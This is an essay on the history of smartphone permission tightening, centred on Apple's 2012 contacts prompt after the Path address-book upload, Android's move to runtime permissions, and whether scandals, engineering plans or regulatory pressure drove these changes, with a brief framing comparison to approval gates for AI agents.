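# Incidents That Led Platforms to Tighten Smartphone Permissions, and Whether AI Agent Tools Will Follow the Same Pattern

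## How phone permissions were graded, and what it means to reclassify one

A smartphone permission is the operating system's authorisation for an app to use a kind of data, such as the contact list, or a device function, such as the camera. Apple sets the rules for the iPhone's operating system, iOS, and Google sets them for Android. Between 2012 and 2019 both companies put several kinds of data, notably contacts, location and call logs, behind stricter permissions. They often did so after a public scandal over an app that had misused the data, but it is harder to show that the scandals caused the changes. The makers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, now face a similar decision about which actions an agent may take freely and which need a person's approval.

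### Why an operating system grades permissions

On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so a malicious program can read and overwrite that person's files without breaking through any security boundary. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) describes the different design that Google's engineers followed for phones, in which an app is a party in its own right and does not automatically act with the user's authority. Android gives each app a separate identity and a sandbox, a closed area that holds the app's own files. The app has to go through the system for anything outside the sandbox. For example, an app that needs the phone's position sends a request to the location service, which checks whether that app's identity holds the location permission before it replies.

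The system could ask the user about every such request, but people who see a dialog for every action soon stop reading dialogs. Most requests do not need one anyway. An app that changes the wallpaper can do little harm, while one that reads text messages can do a lot, and one that sends them can run up a bill. There are also too many permissions to discuss one by one. Vidas, Christin and Cranor, in *Curbing Android Permission Creep*, put Android's total at about 130.

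Platforms therefore grade permissions by how hard they are for an app to get. In the lowest tier, apps get access automatically. In the second, the user grants access when installing the app, and in the third, the user grants it in response to a prompt. Only approved apps can have access in the fourth tier, and only apps supplied by the platform or the phone's manufacturer can have it in the fifth. Reclassification means moving a capability to another tier, or splitting off part of it so that the platform can treat that part separately.

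### Android and the iPhone at the start of 2012

Android users granted an app's permissions when they installed it, an arrangement called the install-time grant. The developer listed the permissions in a file called the manifest, the phone displayed the list, and the user either accepted all of it or did without the app. A user could not, for example, let a messaging app read their contacts but deny it their location.

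Google sorted permissions by "protection level", defined in Android's *&lt;permission&gt;* reference page. A normal permission carried little risk, and the system granted it automatically. A dangerous permission gave an app private data or control over the device that could hurt the user, so it needed the user's acceptance. A signature permission went only to apps with the same cryptographic signature as the software that had defined it, so outside apps couldn't get the system's own signature permissions.

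A permission can move to a different tier without changing its protection level. Google's definition of "dangerous" ruled out a purely automatic grant but did not specify how the user would confirm. When Google switched to runtime prompts in 2015, the dangerous permissions moved up a tier but kept their label.

Google asked for permissions at installation because granting them while an app was running "complicates the user experience to the detriment of security", according to *System Permissions*, its guide for Android developers. The Android Open Source Project's *Application security* (2014) argues that people installing an app are already weighing it up, have not yet paid for it or grown used to it, and can still choose a competitor. It also argues that repeated dialogs train people to press "OK".

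The weakness of an install-time list is that people had to judge it before seeing how the app used anything on it. *iOS permission dialogs* (2012), by the developer of the reading app Instapaper, describes the problem from a developer's perspective. Instapaper used location only for an optional setting that darkened the screen after sunset, and contacts only for optional conveniences. The list would have presented both as things the app needed, and some customers would have decided not to install it.

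The iPhone used runtime prompts, but only for a few things. A runtime prompt is a permission request that appears while the app is in use and that the user can refuse without losing the app. Apple's vice president for software technology explained the location prompt to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Dr. Guy “Bud” Tribble* (Tribble, 2011). An app's first request for location always produced a box with the choices "Don't Allow" and "OK", and no app, including Apple's own, could override it. By early 2012, push notifications and access to the user's Twitter account also had prompts.

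*iPhone Privacy* (Seriot, 2010) demonstrated that any app from Apple's App Store could read the whole address book without the owner's knowledge, and could also change or delete entries. The iPhone had no permission prompt for contacts at the time.

For data of this kind, Apple relied on contracts with developers and on App Store review, which checked every app before it went on sale. Tribble told the senators that Apple did not monitor apps after that unless a problem came up. Seriot thought the review was easy to beat, because Apple received the finished program without its source code and about 10,000 submissions arrived each week. A developer could have the app wait until a later date to begin collecting data. Seriot had to guess at the reviewers' methods from the apps they rejected, but such a delay would get past any test that ends when the app goes on sale.

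*Understanding iOS Privacy* (Smith, 2012) listed what an app could access on iOS 5, then the current version. Compared with Android's rules, the list makes it hard to call either system stricter.

| Data | Android, early 2012 | iPhone, early 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Granted at install | Granted by a prompt |
| Contacts | Granted at install | Automatic |
| Calendar | Granted at install | Automatic |
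| Text messages | Granted at install | Closed to outside apps |

On the iPhone, an app that had the user's permission to access location could also read all of their photos. This was presumably because photos include the coordinates where the user took them.

### Groups, target versions and exemptions

How much a change of tier alters in practice depends, on Android, on some machinery that users rarely notice.

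A permission group is a set of related permissions that the user sees as one request. The contacts group in Android's 2015 preview notes, for example, covered both reading and writing the user's contacts. When Android listed permissions at install time, groups only organized the display. With runtime prompts, they also affected which permissions an app could get without the user's approval. According to Android's guide for system developers, once a user has granted one permission in a group, the system grants the next one on request without asking again. An app with permission to read contacts could therefore get permission to change them without another prompt. Moving a permission out of a group can thus protect it even if its protection level stays the same.

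An app's target version is the Android version its developer declares it was built for, and it determines which permission rules apply. Android 6 (level 23) introduced runtime prompts. On an Android 6 phone, an app that declares level 23 has to ask for permissions while it is running, whereas an app that declares level 22 still gets them at installation. The tier therefore depends on the declared level, even for the same data on the same phone. Developers could put off the new rules by not raising that level, until Google began to require new apps and updates in its Play store to declare a recent version.

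A compatibility exemption lets apps built for an older version keep access that newer apps must request. The earliest Android apps could write to the phone's shared storage freely. Google added a permission for this at API level 4, and the system automatically adds it to the manifest of any app that declares level 3 or lower. Without this exemption, working apps would have broken. But it also means that a restriction applies first to the newest apps and may never apply to those that nobody updates. Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur (2026), in *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, note that at least seven Android API levels have been in use at any one time since 2014, so old and new rules apply at the same time for years.

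### Five ways to tighten access

The most visible way to reclassify a permission is to add a prompt, so that the user decides for each app. Apple did this for contacts in iOS 6 after an outcry over the social app Path, which had uploaded users' address books, as MacRumors' *Apple Requires User Permission Before Apps Can Access Personal Data* (2012) reported. The platform decides how to treat apps already on the phone. Apple had announced that any app wanting contacts would need approval, with no exception for old ones. Google was more lenient in 2015. The Android Open Source Project explains that existing apps kept their permissions when a phone moved to Android 6, although users could now withdraw them. Because an old app might crash if it were refused access, the system lets its request fail quietly.

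Android also has a stricter class of permissions, for which an app cannot show a prompt and the user has to find the right page in the settings. Google moved the permission to change system settings into this class with Android 6.

A permission prompt controls whether an app can access data but not how the app uses it. Smith pointed out that an app with a good reason to read the address book can still misuse the contacts, and a user who sees that reason will probably allow access.

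A platform can also split one permission into two. In Android 10, Google separated background location access from access while the app is open, so a user can let a map app track a journey without letting it track them at other times. The user still decides, but each decision covers less. Apps already installed kept their permissions when the phone was upgraded to Android 10, and users could change them in the settings. Seriot had proposed a similar split for the iPhone's address book, with separate requests for reading and editing, because a quick-dialling app needs to read contacts but has no reason to edit them.

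A store rule limits which apps may ask for a permission without changing the phone's software. The company that runs the store declines to list apps that break the rule, and the user never learns of the decision. In 2011, for example, Apple's developer agreement let an app collect location only for a function directly relevant to its use. Store rules are quick to introduce because they don't require a new version of the operating system. However, the store applies them when a developer submits an app or an update, so they don't affect copies already on people's phones. On Android, they also don't cover apps that users install from outside Google's store.

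The fourth way is to restrict the permission in the operating system to apps on an approved list, as Google did with call logs and text messages in Android 10. The system refuses the permission to any other app, even if the user would have granted it. The system itself approves some apps, such as the phone's default dialler. For most others, the installer decides, and the installer is usually the app store. Users cannot add apps to the list. Apps already on a phone when it was upgraded from Android 9 to Android 10 were added automatically. According to Android's guide for system developers, the system also approves all restricted permissions if the installer does not specify which ones to approve, so the strictness of the restriction depends on the store.

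Finally, the platform can remove access for every app at once, and neither the user nor the store can make an exception. Google did this in Android 6 with a set of debugging files that, by Mayrhofer and colleagues' count, had exposed 9% of the flaws in the system's core that apps could reach. Removal affects installed apps as well as new ones unless they have a compatibility exemption, so Google typically issues warnings in one version and enforces the change in the next. Platforms can reduce the disruption by offering a narrower substitute. Android's contact picker, for instance, gives an app only the contact that the user selects.

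These differences make it harder to date a reclassification. A company may announce a new rule within weeks of a scandal while older apps keep access to the data for years, and an exemption can even cover the app that caused the scandal.

### Incidents, warnings and legal actions

An incident is a publicly reported case of misuse or harm. Seriot's history of the early iPhone describes several, including two that led Apple to remove an app from the App Store. In July 2008 Apple removed the game Aurora Feint because it uploaded players' entire contact lists to the developer's server. In September 2009 Apple removed MogoRoad, a Swiss traffic app, after users complained of sales calls from the company behind it. Apple later allowed MogoRoad back.

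A researcher's warning is a demonstration that misuse is possible, made before anyone has been harmed. Seriot's paper was one, and it came with SpyPhone, a program that gathered email addresses, recent searches and traces of the owner's movements using only methods open to an ordinary app. Seriot published the code so that others could check the claim. The paper recommended that Apple make apps ask permission to read contacts, as they already had to for location.

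A legal action is a formal step such as a lawsuit or a regulator's order. It may follow an incident so closely that the effects of the two are hard to separate, but it often targets someone other than the platform. In November 2009, plaintiffs filed a federal suit in California over games that had collected players' phone numbers. They sued Storm8, which made the games, rather than Apple. Storm8's games stopped collecting the numbers.

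By the end of January 2010, Apple had seen an incident involving contacts, a lawsuit over phone numbers, and a public warning that included a remedy. It had removed the offending apps, and Storm8 had changed its games. Two years later, any iPhone app could still read the address book without asking the user for permission.

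## Three explanations of why platforms tightened permissions

Apple let iPhone apps read contacts freely despite years of complaints. After the outcry over the app Path in 2012, it promised to make apps ask users for permission. This sequence suggests that the scandal caused the change. However, Google's security engineers describe Google's changes as steps in a long redesign, and legal scholars who study corporate privacy look for whoever made inaction harmful to the company.

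### Access stays open until someone exposes misuse

According to the incident explanation, a platform has little reason to restrict data before a scandal. Easy access to data attracts developers, whose apps help sell phones. Phone owners are unlikely to notice an app copying their contact list, so few complain. Once a researcher or journalist catches an app doing this, leaving the data open becomes a visible problem for the platform, and it restricts the data that the app took.

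Digital-rights groups and researchers seldom state it as a theory, but much of their writing assumes, roughly, that public anger makes companies change their practices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, credited users' anger with making Path apologize for a practice its chief executive had just defended as industry standard. In 2018 EFF drew attention to internal Facebook emails in which staff discussed how to avoid an Android permission dialog and named bad publicity as the risk.

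EFF's sharpest criticism of a platform concerned App Ops, a feature of Android 4.3 that let users install an app and then refuse it particular kinds of data, such as their location. EFF (2013) praised it as a huge step forward, but a day later reported that Google had removed it in Android 4.4.2. Google told EFF that the feature was experimental, had been released by accident, and could break some apps. EFF was suspicious of this explanation and thought the breakage was easy to avoid, since the phone could give an app an empty address book or a false location. It called the lack of such controls "a Stygian hole in the Android security model" and said it now doubted that Google cared about the problem. The incident explanation fits Google's behaviour, since Google had at least a rough version of the remedy but no scandal large enough to make it finish the feature.

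A plausible motive also supports this explanation. *How Decisions by Apple and Google obstruct App Privacy* (Kollnig and Shadbolt) links Google's leniency towards apps to its advertising income, which made up 80% of its parent company's revenue in 2020. Apps supply Google with advertising space and data about users. Developers also have an interest in open access. *Mobile Privacy and Business-to-Platform Dependencies* (Ó Fathaigh, van Hoboken and van Eijk, 2018) quotes a securities filing in which Activision Blizzard, the owner of the game Candy Crush Saga, warned investors that it depended on mobile platforms and could suffer if those platforms had to change how developers get consumers' personal information.

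This motive fits Google better than Apple, which earns most of its money from devices and, as Kollnig and Shadbolt note, has made privacy a selling point. Yet in early 2012 the iPhone automatically gave apps access to the address book, while Android did not.

Some evidence suggests that platforms tolerate data collection that nobody has complained about. *Who Knows What About Me* reports tests of 110 of the most popular free apps in mid-2014. In those tests, 73% of the Android apps shared personal information such as email addresses with third parties, and 47% of the iPhone apps shared location data. Neither system required an app to notify users when it shared something they had typed, such as a search term. But these findings concern what apps did with data once they had it, and they offer little evidence of when a platform will move a permission to a stricter tier.

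### Platforms follow an engineering plan

In the planning explanation, incidents play a smaller role. Designers choose what to change by reviewing their own system and reading research on how people use it, and the timing depends largely on the release schedule. A scandal may speed up a change or draw attention to it, but it does not determine the design.

Mayrhofer and colleagues describe Android's move to runtime prompts as "a direct result of the realization" that users were not equipped to judge permissions at installation, and they cite user studies in support. The change also follows from two principles they set out for the whole system, that an operating system should not ask people to make hard technical decisions they lack the skill to make, and that people should be able to undo a decision they regret. The install-time list violated both principles, whether or not any app had abused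 it.

Later versions continued in the same direction. Android 11 extended Android 10's "only while using the app" choice from location to the camera and microphone, and added one-time permissions. *Aper* (2022) traces a similar pattern in Android's programming interfaces, the functions through which apps ask the system for data or services. When Google changed which permission an interface required between Android 6 and Android 11, the new permission had the same protection level as the old one or a higher one in all but a few cases. Most of this work drew no public attention. Of the 580 protected interfaces new in Android 11, only 29 required a dangerous permission, the level that covers users' private data. A plan would produce this steady drift towards stricter rules, but a steady supply of incidents could also produce it.

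Planning can also explain delays that look like indifference. Android Authority's *Android head explains reasoning behind new permission system* (2015) summarizes an interview in which Hiroshi Lockheimer, then Google's head of engineering for Android and Chrome, explained why App Ops was removed. Since 2008, developers had written Android apps assuming that nobody would later switch off parts of them. Lockheimer said Google could not simply give users a switch, because it also had to move apps from asking for permissions at installation to asking during use. A major release let Google supply the interfaces developers needed for this change.

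Google (2015) announced that release, Android 6, about a year and a half after withdrawing App Ops. Google gave practical reasons for the new prompts, saying that people would see each request in context and could start using an app sooner. Lake (2015), in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, told developers that this was one of the largest changes ever to Android's permissions.

The permission design in Android 6 resembled what EFF had proposed in 2013, which was to give older apps false data and newer ones a documented way to handle a refusal. Under Android 6, an older app received blank data if the user withdrew a permission, and a newer app had to be written to handle a refusal. EFF can fairly say that the remedy was already known, but Google can reply that EFF's version required a new level of the programming interface, and therefore a new Android release.

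The evidence of planning is weaker for Apple. The iPhone already had a location prompt before the Path incident, which Tribble had described to the Senate in 2011, so Apple could have quickly extended that design to contacts without having planned to.

Mayrhofer and colleagues write that the rules of Android's security model grew out of practical experience rather than theory. For example, Google restricted accessibility services, which let software read and operate the screen for disabled users, after apps had abused them. Misuse therefore matters in the planning explanation too, because engineers learn from it. But they may learn of it from their own monitoring long before the public does, whereas the incident explanation requires the misuse to become public.

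This evidence calls for caution because Mayrhofer, Lockheimer and Lake all worked for Google, and a company would rather say that it carried out a plan than that a scandal forced it to act. Google likewise presented its 2018 limits on call logs as a result of Project Strobe, an internal review of outside developers' access to data. The best evidence of a plan would be a document or software from before the scandal.

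### Outsiders make inaction expensive

According to the pressure explanation, a platform acts on misuse when a legislator, a regulator, the press or a competitor puts enough pressure on it. Without that pressure, it may do nothing even when both it and the public know about the misuse.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two law professors at Berkeley, developed this idea for companies in general. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers considered them leaders in the field. Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with critics who had called American privacy law weak and incomplete. But the interviews showed that companies were also responding to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to privacy advocates, the market and the media. These pressures had moved attention beyond formal notice and consent,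 towards whether a company was violating its customers' expectations.

They gave Yahoo as an example in an interview with the legal scholar Daniel Solove. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. Lawsuits, public condemnation and a hostile congressional hearing followed. Several years later Yahoo went to a secret court to fight demands from the US National Security Agency for its customers' data. The law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more authority and money.

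If pressure works this way, it can be hard to distinguish from planning. For example, a hearing might lead a company to hire privacy staff, who years later recommend a stricter permission during an ordinary review. The company could then truthfully say that the change came from inside. But Bamberger and Mulligan studied privacy offices, not the design of phone software, so applying their argument to permission tiers extends it beyond what they studied.

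Platforms did come under pressure of this kind. On 22 February 2012, Apple, Google and four other companies agreed to a statement of privacy principles with California's attorney general. According to Mondaq, the statement was not binding, and one of its principles was that apps collecting personal data should post a privacy policy where the law required one. This is a much weaker measure than a permission prompt. In January 2013, the attorney general issued recommendations that, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), explicitly went beyond existing law.

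WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Mobile Privacy Disclosures Report* explains that in February 2013 the FTC's staff treated platforms as gatekeepers for the apps in their stores. The staff recommended that platforms inform users and obtain their express consent just before an app collected location or other sensitive data. They also suggested a "dashboard" where people could check what their apps had accessed. These recommendations were not legally binding, but Kollnig and Shadbolt observe that Apple and Google followed many of them.

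The dates make it hard to credit the FTC report with the prompts themselves. Apple introduced its contacts prompt in iOS 6 in 2012, before the report came out, and Google announced runtime prompts more than two years after it. The pressure explanation would therefore have to rely on earlier pressure on Apple, such as the 2011 Senate hearing, and on slower or later pressure on Google.

Regulators also aimed their penalties at developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, interpreted the FTC's settlements with Path and with the maker of a flashlight app as signals to developers to be honest about the data they collected (*Goldenshores Case Demonstrates Flaws in Current Mobile Privacy Practices*, 2013). Neither settlement imposed a direct cost on Apple or Google. Van Hoboken and Ó Fathaigh write in *Smartphone platforms as privacy regulators* that platform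 policies can nevertheless "make or break" users' enjoyment of privacy. Kollnig and Shadbolt report that Van Hoboken and Ó Fathaigh argued that Apple and Google increasingly act as privacy regulators, with limited oversight, and proposed that the law require both companies to disclose what they do about privacy.

Competitors can apply pressure without any official involvement, because a company that promotes its phones as private gives critics a standard for judging its rivals. When EFF complained about the removal of App Ops, it added that Apple had fixed the same problem years before.

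### Four questions on which the explanations differ

The explanations overlap, because a scandal can both give engineers evidence and provide a reason for a hearing. But they lead to different expectations about what we should find in the record.

| Question | Incident explanation | Planning explanation | Pressure explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change begin after the incident? | Yes, soon after | No, work was already under way | Yes, but only once outsiders had raised the cost of inaction |
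| Had the same misuse occurred earlier without any change? | No | Possibly, since the schedule matters more | Yes, when it brought little pressure |
| Did the change match the incident or go wider? | Matched it | Went wider, covering similar data | Matched what outsiders had asked for |
| Did comparable changes happen without an incident? | Rarely or never | Yes, regularly | Yes, if a law, regulator or competitor pushed for them |

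Outsiders usually see only the announcement of a change, so its release is easier to date than the start of the work, which may have begun years earlier. A quick announcement does not prove that the work was already under way, because although a company cannot redesign thousands of interfaces in a week, it can decide in a week to use an existing prompt for another kind of data. Abandoned features like App Ops show what a company was trying before it announced anything.

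The incident explanation has the most trouble accounting for earlier misuse. If an app did the same thing years before and the platform only removed that app, then exposing the misuse was not enough to change the permissions. A defender can answer that too few people heard about the earlier case. That may be right, but it largely supports the pressure explanation, because it makes public attention the deciding factor rather than the misuse itself.

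The scope of a change is weaker evidence than its timing. A company following a plan might still restrict one kind of data at a time, and a company that has just had a scandal over contacts might also restrict calendars and photos to avoid another. Comparing the new rule with specific demands helps. If a regulator had asked for consent before apps collected location, and the platform added exactly that requirement but left similar data alone, pressure would be the better explanation.

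Changes without an incident are easy to overlook when a history starts from famous scandals, because every change it covers will have a scandal before it. A fair test has to include changes that followed no incident and scandals that led to no change. It also needs a strict standard for pressure, because journalists and politicians criticize phone companies so often that some criticism will precede almost any new rule. Anyone who attributes a change to pressure should have to identify a particular hearing, order, law or rival product that came before the company began work on the change.

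## Contacts: the Path upload of 2012 and Apple's consent prompt

The iPhone's address book looks like the best evidence that incidents lead platforms to tighten permissions. On 8 February 2012 a developer revealed that the social app Path was uploading its users' contacts. A week later Apple promised to make apps ask permission first, and it added the prompt that September in iOS 6. But Apple had removed another app for much the same behaviour in 2008 without restricting access to the address book. It also made its 2012 promise on the day that two members of Congress released a letter to its chief executive about Path.

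### The misuse of 2008 and the warning of 2010

Aurora Feint, the game Apple removed in July 2008, had a community feature that showed players which of their friends were playing. When a player turned it on, the game sent the phone's contact list to the developers' server and looked for matches. Gizmodo's *Aurora Feint iPhone App Delisted For Lousy Security Practices* reported that the list travelled unencrypted, so anyone who intercepted the connection could read it.

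The developers explained on their forum that they had discovered Apple's development kit let them read the contact list, and they thought automatic matching would save players from typing on the iPhone's keyboard. They said they had built the game in ten weeks and put off the security work until they knew whether it would be a hit. Nobody who tried the game before its release had asked about the contacts, they said.

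The game soon returned to the App Store. According to Gizmodo's *Aurora Feint iPhone Game Is Back Sans Security Concerns*, the game now notified players before reading their contacts, waited for them to press a button, encrypted the list and kept no copy on the server. The developers also planned to replace contact matching with codes that friends could exchange. These changes applied only to Aurora Feint, and other developers could still use the same function in Apple's kit just as freely.

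Seriot's 2010 paper described risks beyond unwanted email. Many Mac users kept door codes or bank account details in the notes field of their contacts, and those notes were copied to the phone along with the names. A malicious app could also edit contacts. If it replaced a friend's email address with the attacker's, the owner might send the attacker a confidential message without noticing, because Apple's Mail app displayed only the name.

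Seriot suspected that Apple had left the address book open on purpose. The functions for reading it closely resembled those on the Mac, except that Apple had omitted the "Me" record, which identifies the owner. If that guess is right, Apple had thought about the owner's privacy but not the privacy of the owner's contacts.

Seriot proposed a prompt for contacts, as well as a method that would spare users repeated dialogs. Developers would declare what data and web addresses their app needed, and Apple's reviewers would check that the list was tight enough. Apple introduced neither remedy for contacts before the Path scandal, so exposing the problem was not enough on its own to move contacts to a stricter tier.

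### How Thampi found the upload

Path was a social network on which people shared photos, thoughts and their location with up to 150 friends. It advertised itself as "private by default". Arun Thampi, a developer in Singapore, wanted to build a Mac version at a company hackathon and needed to see how the iPhone app communicated with Path's servers. In *Path uploads your entire iPhone address book to its servers*, Thampi (2012) describes running the app's traffic through mitmproxy, a tool that sits between a device and the internet and displays each request.

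One of the requests contained Thampi's whole address book, with full names, email addresses and phone numbers. Thampi could not remember agreeing to this, so he created a new Path account and tried again, with the same result. He wrote in his post that he was not accusing Path of anything nefarious, and he wondered how many other iPhone apps did the same.

The FTC later alleged that Path had collected more than Thampi listed, including postal addresses, dates of birth, and Facebook and Twitter usernames where the phone's owner had stored them. Path's "Add Friends" feature offered three ways to find people, and only one used the phone's contacts, but the app uploaded the address book whichever one the user chose. It did so when the user first opened version 2.0 and again whenever they signed back in. In this respect Path behaved worse than Aurora Feint, which took contacts only from players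 who had turned on the community feature.

Path may have encrypted the contacts in transit. The web address in Thampi's post begins with "https", which indicates an encrypted connection, although Raicu, in *Apps and Privacy*, describes the contacts as unencrypted.

Dave Morin, Path's chief executive, replied in the comments on the post that Path used the contacts to connect people with friends and family and to tell them when someone they knew joined, and for "nothing more". Raicu adds that Morin called this an "industry best practice". Morin also said that Path had added an opt-in to its Android app a few weeks earlier, and that the same change to the iPhone app was awaiting Apple's approval. If so, Path had begun to fix the problem before anyone exposed it, and the scandal can only have sped up the fix.

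Morin's first reply did not calm users, and within a day he apologized. Path promised to delete the contacts it had stored and released a version that uploaded contacts only with the user's permission. EFF reported that researchers had by then found similar behaviour in other apps, including the photo-sharing service Hipster, which also apologized.

The designer Dustin Curtis wrote that many iPhone developers quietly regarded uploading address books as acceptable. He said that 13 of the 15 developers of popular apps he surveyed had a contacts database with millions of records. The survey was informal and the companies were unnamed, so the figure is a weak measurement. But it meant Apple had to answer for an apparently common practice, and it could hardly remove most of the popular social apps as it could a single careless game.

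### Congress writes to Apple

Apple's App Store guidelines already required apps to get permission before transmitting data about a user, yet Path had passed review. Henry Waxman and G. K. Butterfield, the senior Democrats on a House committee and subcommittee responsible for commerce, raised this in a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, dated 15 February 2012.

TMCnet's *Ranking Members Waxman and Butterfield Want Answers from Apple* (2012) reproduces the letter, in which Waxman and Butterfield cited Curtis's survey and asked how Apple checked apps against its privacy rules, whether it counted the address book as "data about a user", and how many apps transmitted contacts with and without consent. They also pointed out that iPhone owners could switch off location for each app, and asked why Apple had not offered the same control for contacts.

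That day, Apple spokesman Tom Neumayr told the news agency AFP that apps collecting contacts without permission violated Apple's guidelines. He added that, as with location, any app accessing contacts would need "explicit user approval in a future software release", according to *Apple to seek safeguards for iPhone contact lists* (2012).

The timing suggests that Apple was responding to pressure from lawmakers, not to exposure alone. Apple made its promise a week after Thampi's post but on the day of the letter, and it adopted the remedy implied by the lawmakers' last question. Still, both lawmakers were in the House minority, so they had little formal power to compel Apple. Apple may also have made its decision during a week of bad press and used the letter as the occasion to announce it.

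Cook's written reply, dated 2 March, disclosed less. According to MediaPost's *Lawmakers Request Meeting With Apple Over Privacy*, he said Apple received more than 26,000 submissions a week and rejected about 30% of them, and that the "vast majority" of its 550,000 apps did not collect users' data. He did not say how many apps transmitted address books or how many of those asked users first. Weekly submissions had more than doubled since Seriot argued that some malicious apps would slip through review.

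On 14 March, Waxman and Butterfield asked Apple to brief the committee's staff in person. Their letter, published by Gizmodo Australia, also raised new concerns about apps' access to photographs, which Infosecurity Magazine linked to an article in the *New York Times*. As with contacts, there had already been a warning. Seriot had found in 2010 that any app could read and write to the folder holding the phone's photos.

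On 22 March the two lawmakers wrote to 34 developers of social apps, asking what information they collected, what they did with it and what they told users. iClarified's *Congress Sends Letter to Numerous iOS Developers Demanding Answers on Privacy* (2012) quotes the lawmakers' explanation that they chose the companies from the "Social Networking" list in the App Store's "iPhone Essentials" section. The inquiry therefore covered apps that Apple was promoting. The Next Web's *U.S. Congress grills 34 iOS developers* (2012) lists Twitter, Foodspotting and Path among the recipients.

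### What Apple released

The first contacts prompt appeared on the Mac. On 16 March, Curtis noticed that the latest test version of Apple's desktop system required apps to get permission before reading the address book, as MacRumors' *OS X Mountain Lion Apps Now Ask Permission to Access Contacts* (2012) reported. The Next Web's *OS X Mountain Lion DP 2 now asks permission* (2012) identified this version as the second developer preview and treated the dialog as new. Apple could have included the prompt in the first preview if it had planned it long before Path, so its appearance in the second is weak evidence that Apple built it, or at least decided to release it, after the scandal. It also shows that a month was enough to get a working version to developers.

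iOS 6 followed in September. Apple's *iOS 6.0*, a summary for developers, confirms that the system now asked for permission before an outside app could read contacts, calendars, reminders or the photo library.

Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 6* explains how the prompt worked. The user saw it only the first time an app requested each kind of data, and could later change the answer on a new privacy page in the settings. Until the user agreed, the app received an empty address book, and any attempt to change an entry failed. Developers could add a sentence to the prompt explaining why they wanted the data. One answer covered both reading and editing, so Apple did not adopt Seriot's proposal to ask about them separately.

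Apple may have exempted older apps from the prompt for calendars and reminders to keep them compatible. According to its summary, the prompt applied to apps "linked against iOS 6 and later", meaning those built with the new tools. The summary attaches no such condition to contacts, which matches Apple's promise in February that any app would need approval.

The additional kinds of data are useful evidence because their histories were so different. Photos had attracted a newspaper story and a letter from Congress. Calendars had been as open as contacts but had drawn less attention. In February, the Instapaper developer's *iOS permission dialogs* had said in a footnote that a calendar prompt would be fine, but that careless or unscrupulous developers were more likely to abuse contacts. Reminders had no record of misuse because outside apps couldn't read them until iOS 6, when Apple introduced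 the access and the prompt together.

By September, Apple was applying a general rule to personal data, which went beyond the contacts at issue with Path and the photos Congress had also raised, and covered data that no app had yet been able to take. The planning explanation predicts this kind of wider change, but Apple seems to have made the plan after the scandal. Google changed its rules for the same data more slowly. It separated call logs from Android's contacts permission in 2012, but users still granted access to contacts at installation until 2015.

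### The FTC's case against Path

The FTC announced a settlement with Path on 1 February 2013, more than four months after iOS 6 came out. The $800,000 Path agreed to pay was for allegedly violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act rule, not for taking people's contacts. According to the FTC, Path had knowingly registered about 3,000 children under 13 and collected their personal information without their parents' consent.

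The two charges about contacts concerned deception. The FTC alleged that the "Add Friends" screen misled users into thinking Path would collect contacts only if they chose that option, and that Path's privacy policy listed only routine technical data, such as IP address and browser type, as collected automatically. The cases overlapped because some of the address books Path uploaded belonged to children.

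Path paid no penalty on the contacts charges, but the consent decree in *United States of America v. Path, Inc*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required it to tell users which categories of contact information it wanted and get their express consent before accessing any. That notice had to be separate from any privacy policy or terms of use. Path also had to set up a privacy programme and undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years. It did not admit the FTC's allegations.

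iOS 6 already made Path ask for access on an iPhone. The decree required a more specific notice and covered Android too, but it bound only Path. In its advice to other companies, the FTC warned developers not to assume that the maker of an operating system had thought through the privacy consequences of the access it offered. That put the responsibility on developers rather than Apple. The settlement also came too late to have caused Apple's prompt.

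### Did a prompt solve the problem?

One developer had argued against the prompt before Apple promised it. In *Address Book Security*, Smith (2012) set out three choices for Apple: close the address book to outside apps, add a prompt, or leave things alone. Only closing it would guarantee that apps could not misuse contacts, but that would ruin many useful apps. Smith dismissed the prompt as "security theatre" because Android users had approved the permissions of apps that turned out to be malware.

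Smith wanted Apple to enforce its existing developer agreements more strictly. Smith was surprised that Path had stayed in the store, and thought even a temporary removal would have deterred others. Smith also hoped Apple would make iPhone developers justify the system features they used, as it was starting to do on the Mac. This resembles Seriot's idea of having reviewers check a declared list.

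The App Store's history is evidence against this proposal. Apple punished Aurora Feint in 2008 as a warning to other developers, yet by Curtis's account uploading contacts was still common in 2012. App reviewers also have trouble seeing what happens to data after it leaves the phone, and Smith conceded that review could catch only blatant violations.

The case for prompts depends on when people see them. *iOS permission dialogs* argues that a careful user who would otherwise refuse to share their location with a reading app might agree after turning on a setting that needs it. The same user has reason to refuse a request with no obvious purpose. Path 2.0 accessed the address book as soon as it opened, before the user had asked it to find anyone. A prompt at that moment would at least have shown the user what the app was doing.

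This rebuts the claim that prompts achieve nothing, but Smith's main point still holds. Someone who chose "Find friends from your contacts" would have agreed to the prompt, and Path could then have copied and kept the whole list. Limiting that requires changing how the app works. EFF suggested that Path could hash each email address, turning it into a scrambled code that can be matched against other codes without storing the address. Apple's prompt didn't require this, and gave the same access to apps that hashed addresses as to apps that stored them in full.

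The prompt also appeared for harmless uses of contacts. In July 2012 the Mac developer Red Sweater complained that Apple's new rules made a crash-report form trigger a forbidding dialog about access to the user's contacts. The form filled in the user's own email address to save typing, but an app that needed one entry had to request access to all of them.

### From the whole list to selected contacts

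Apple addressed that problem in 2024 with iOS 18. After a user agrees to share contacts with an app, a second screen lets them share all their contacts or pick individual people, as Digital Trends describes. The user can change the selection later in the settings.

In *Meet the Contact Access Button* (2024), Apple also introduced a button for adding contacts one at a time. Developers can use it to prompt people for more contacts while an app has limited access, according to Apple's *ContactAccessButton*. When a user searches for someone in such an app, the button can show a matching contact that the app cannot yet read. The app gets that contact only if the user taps the button.

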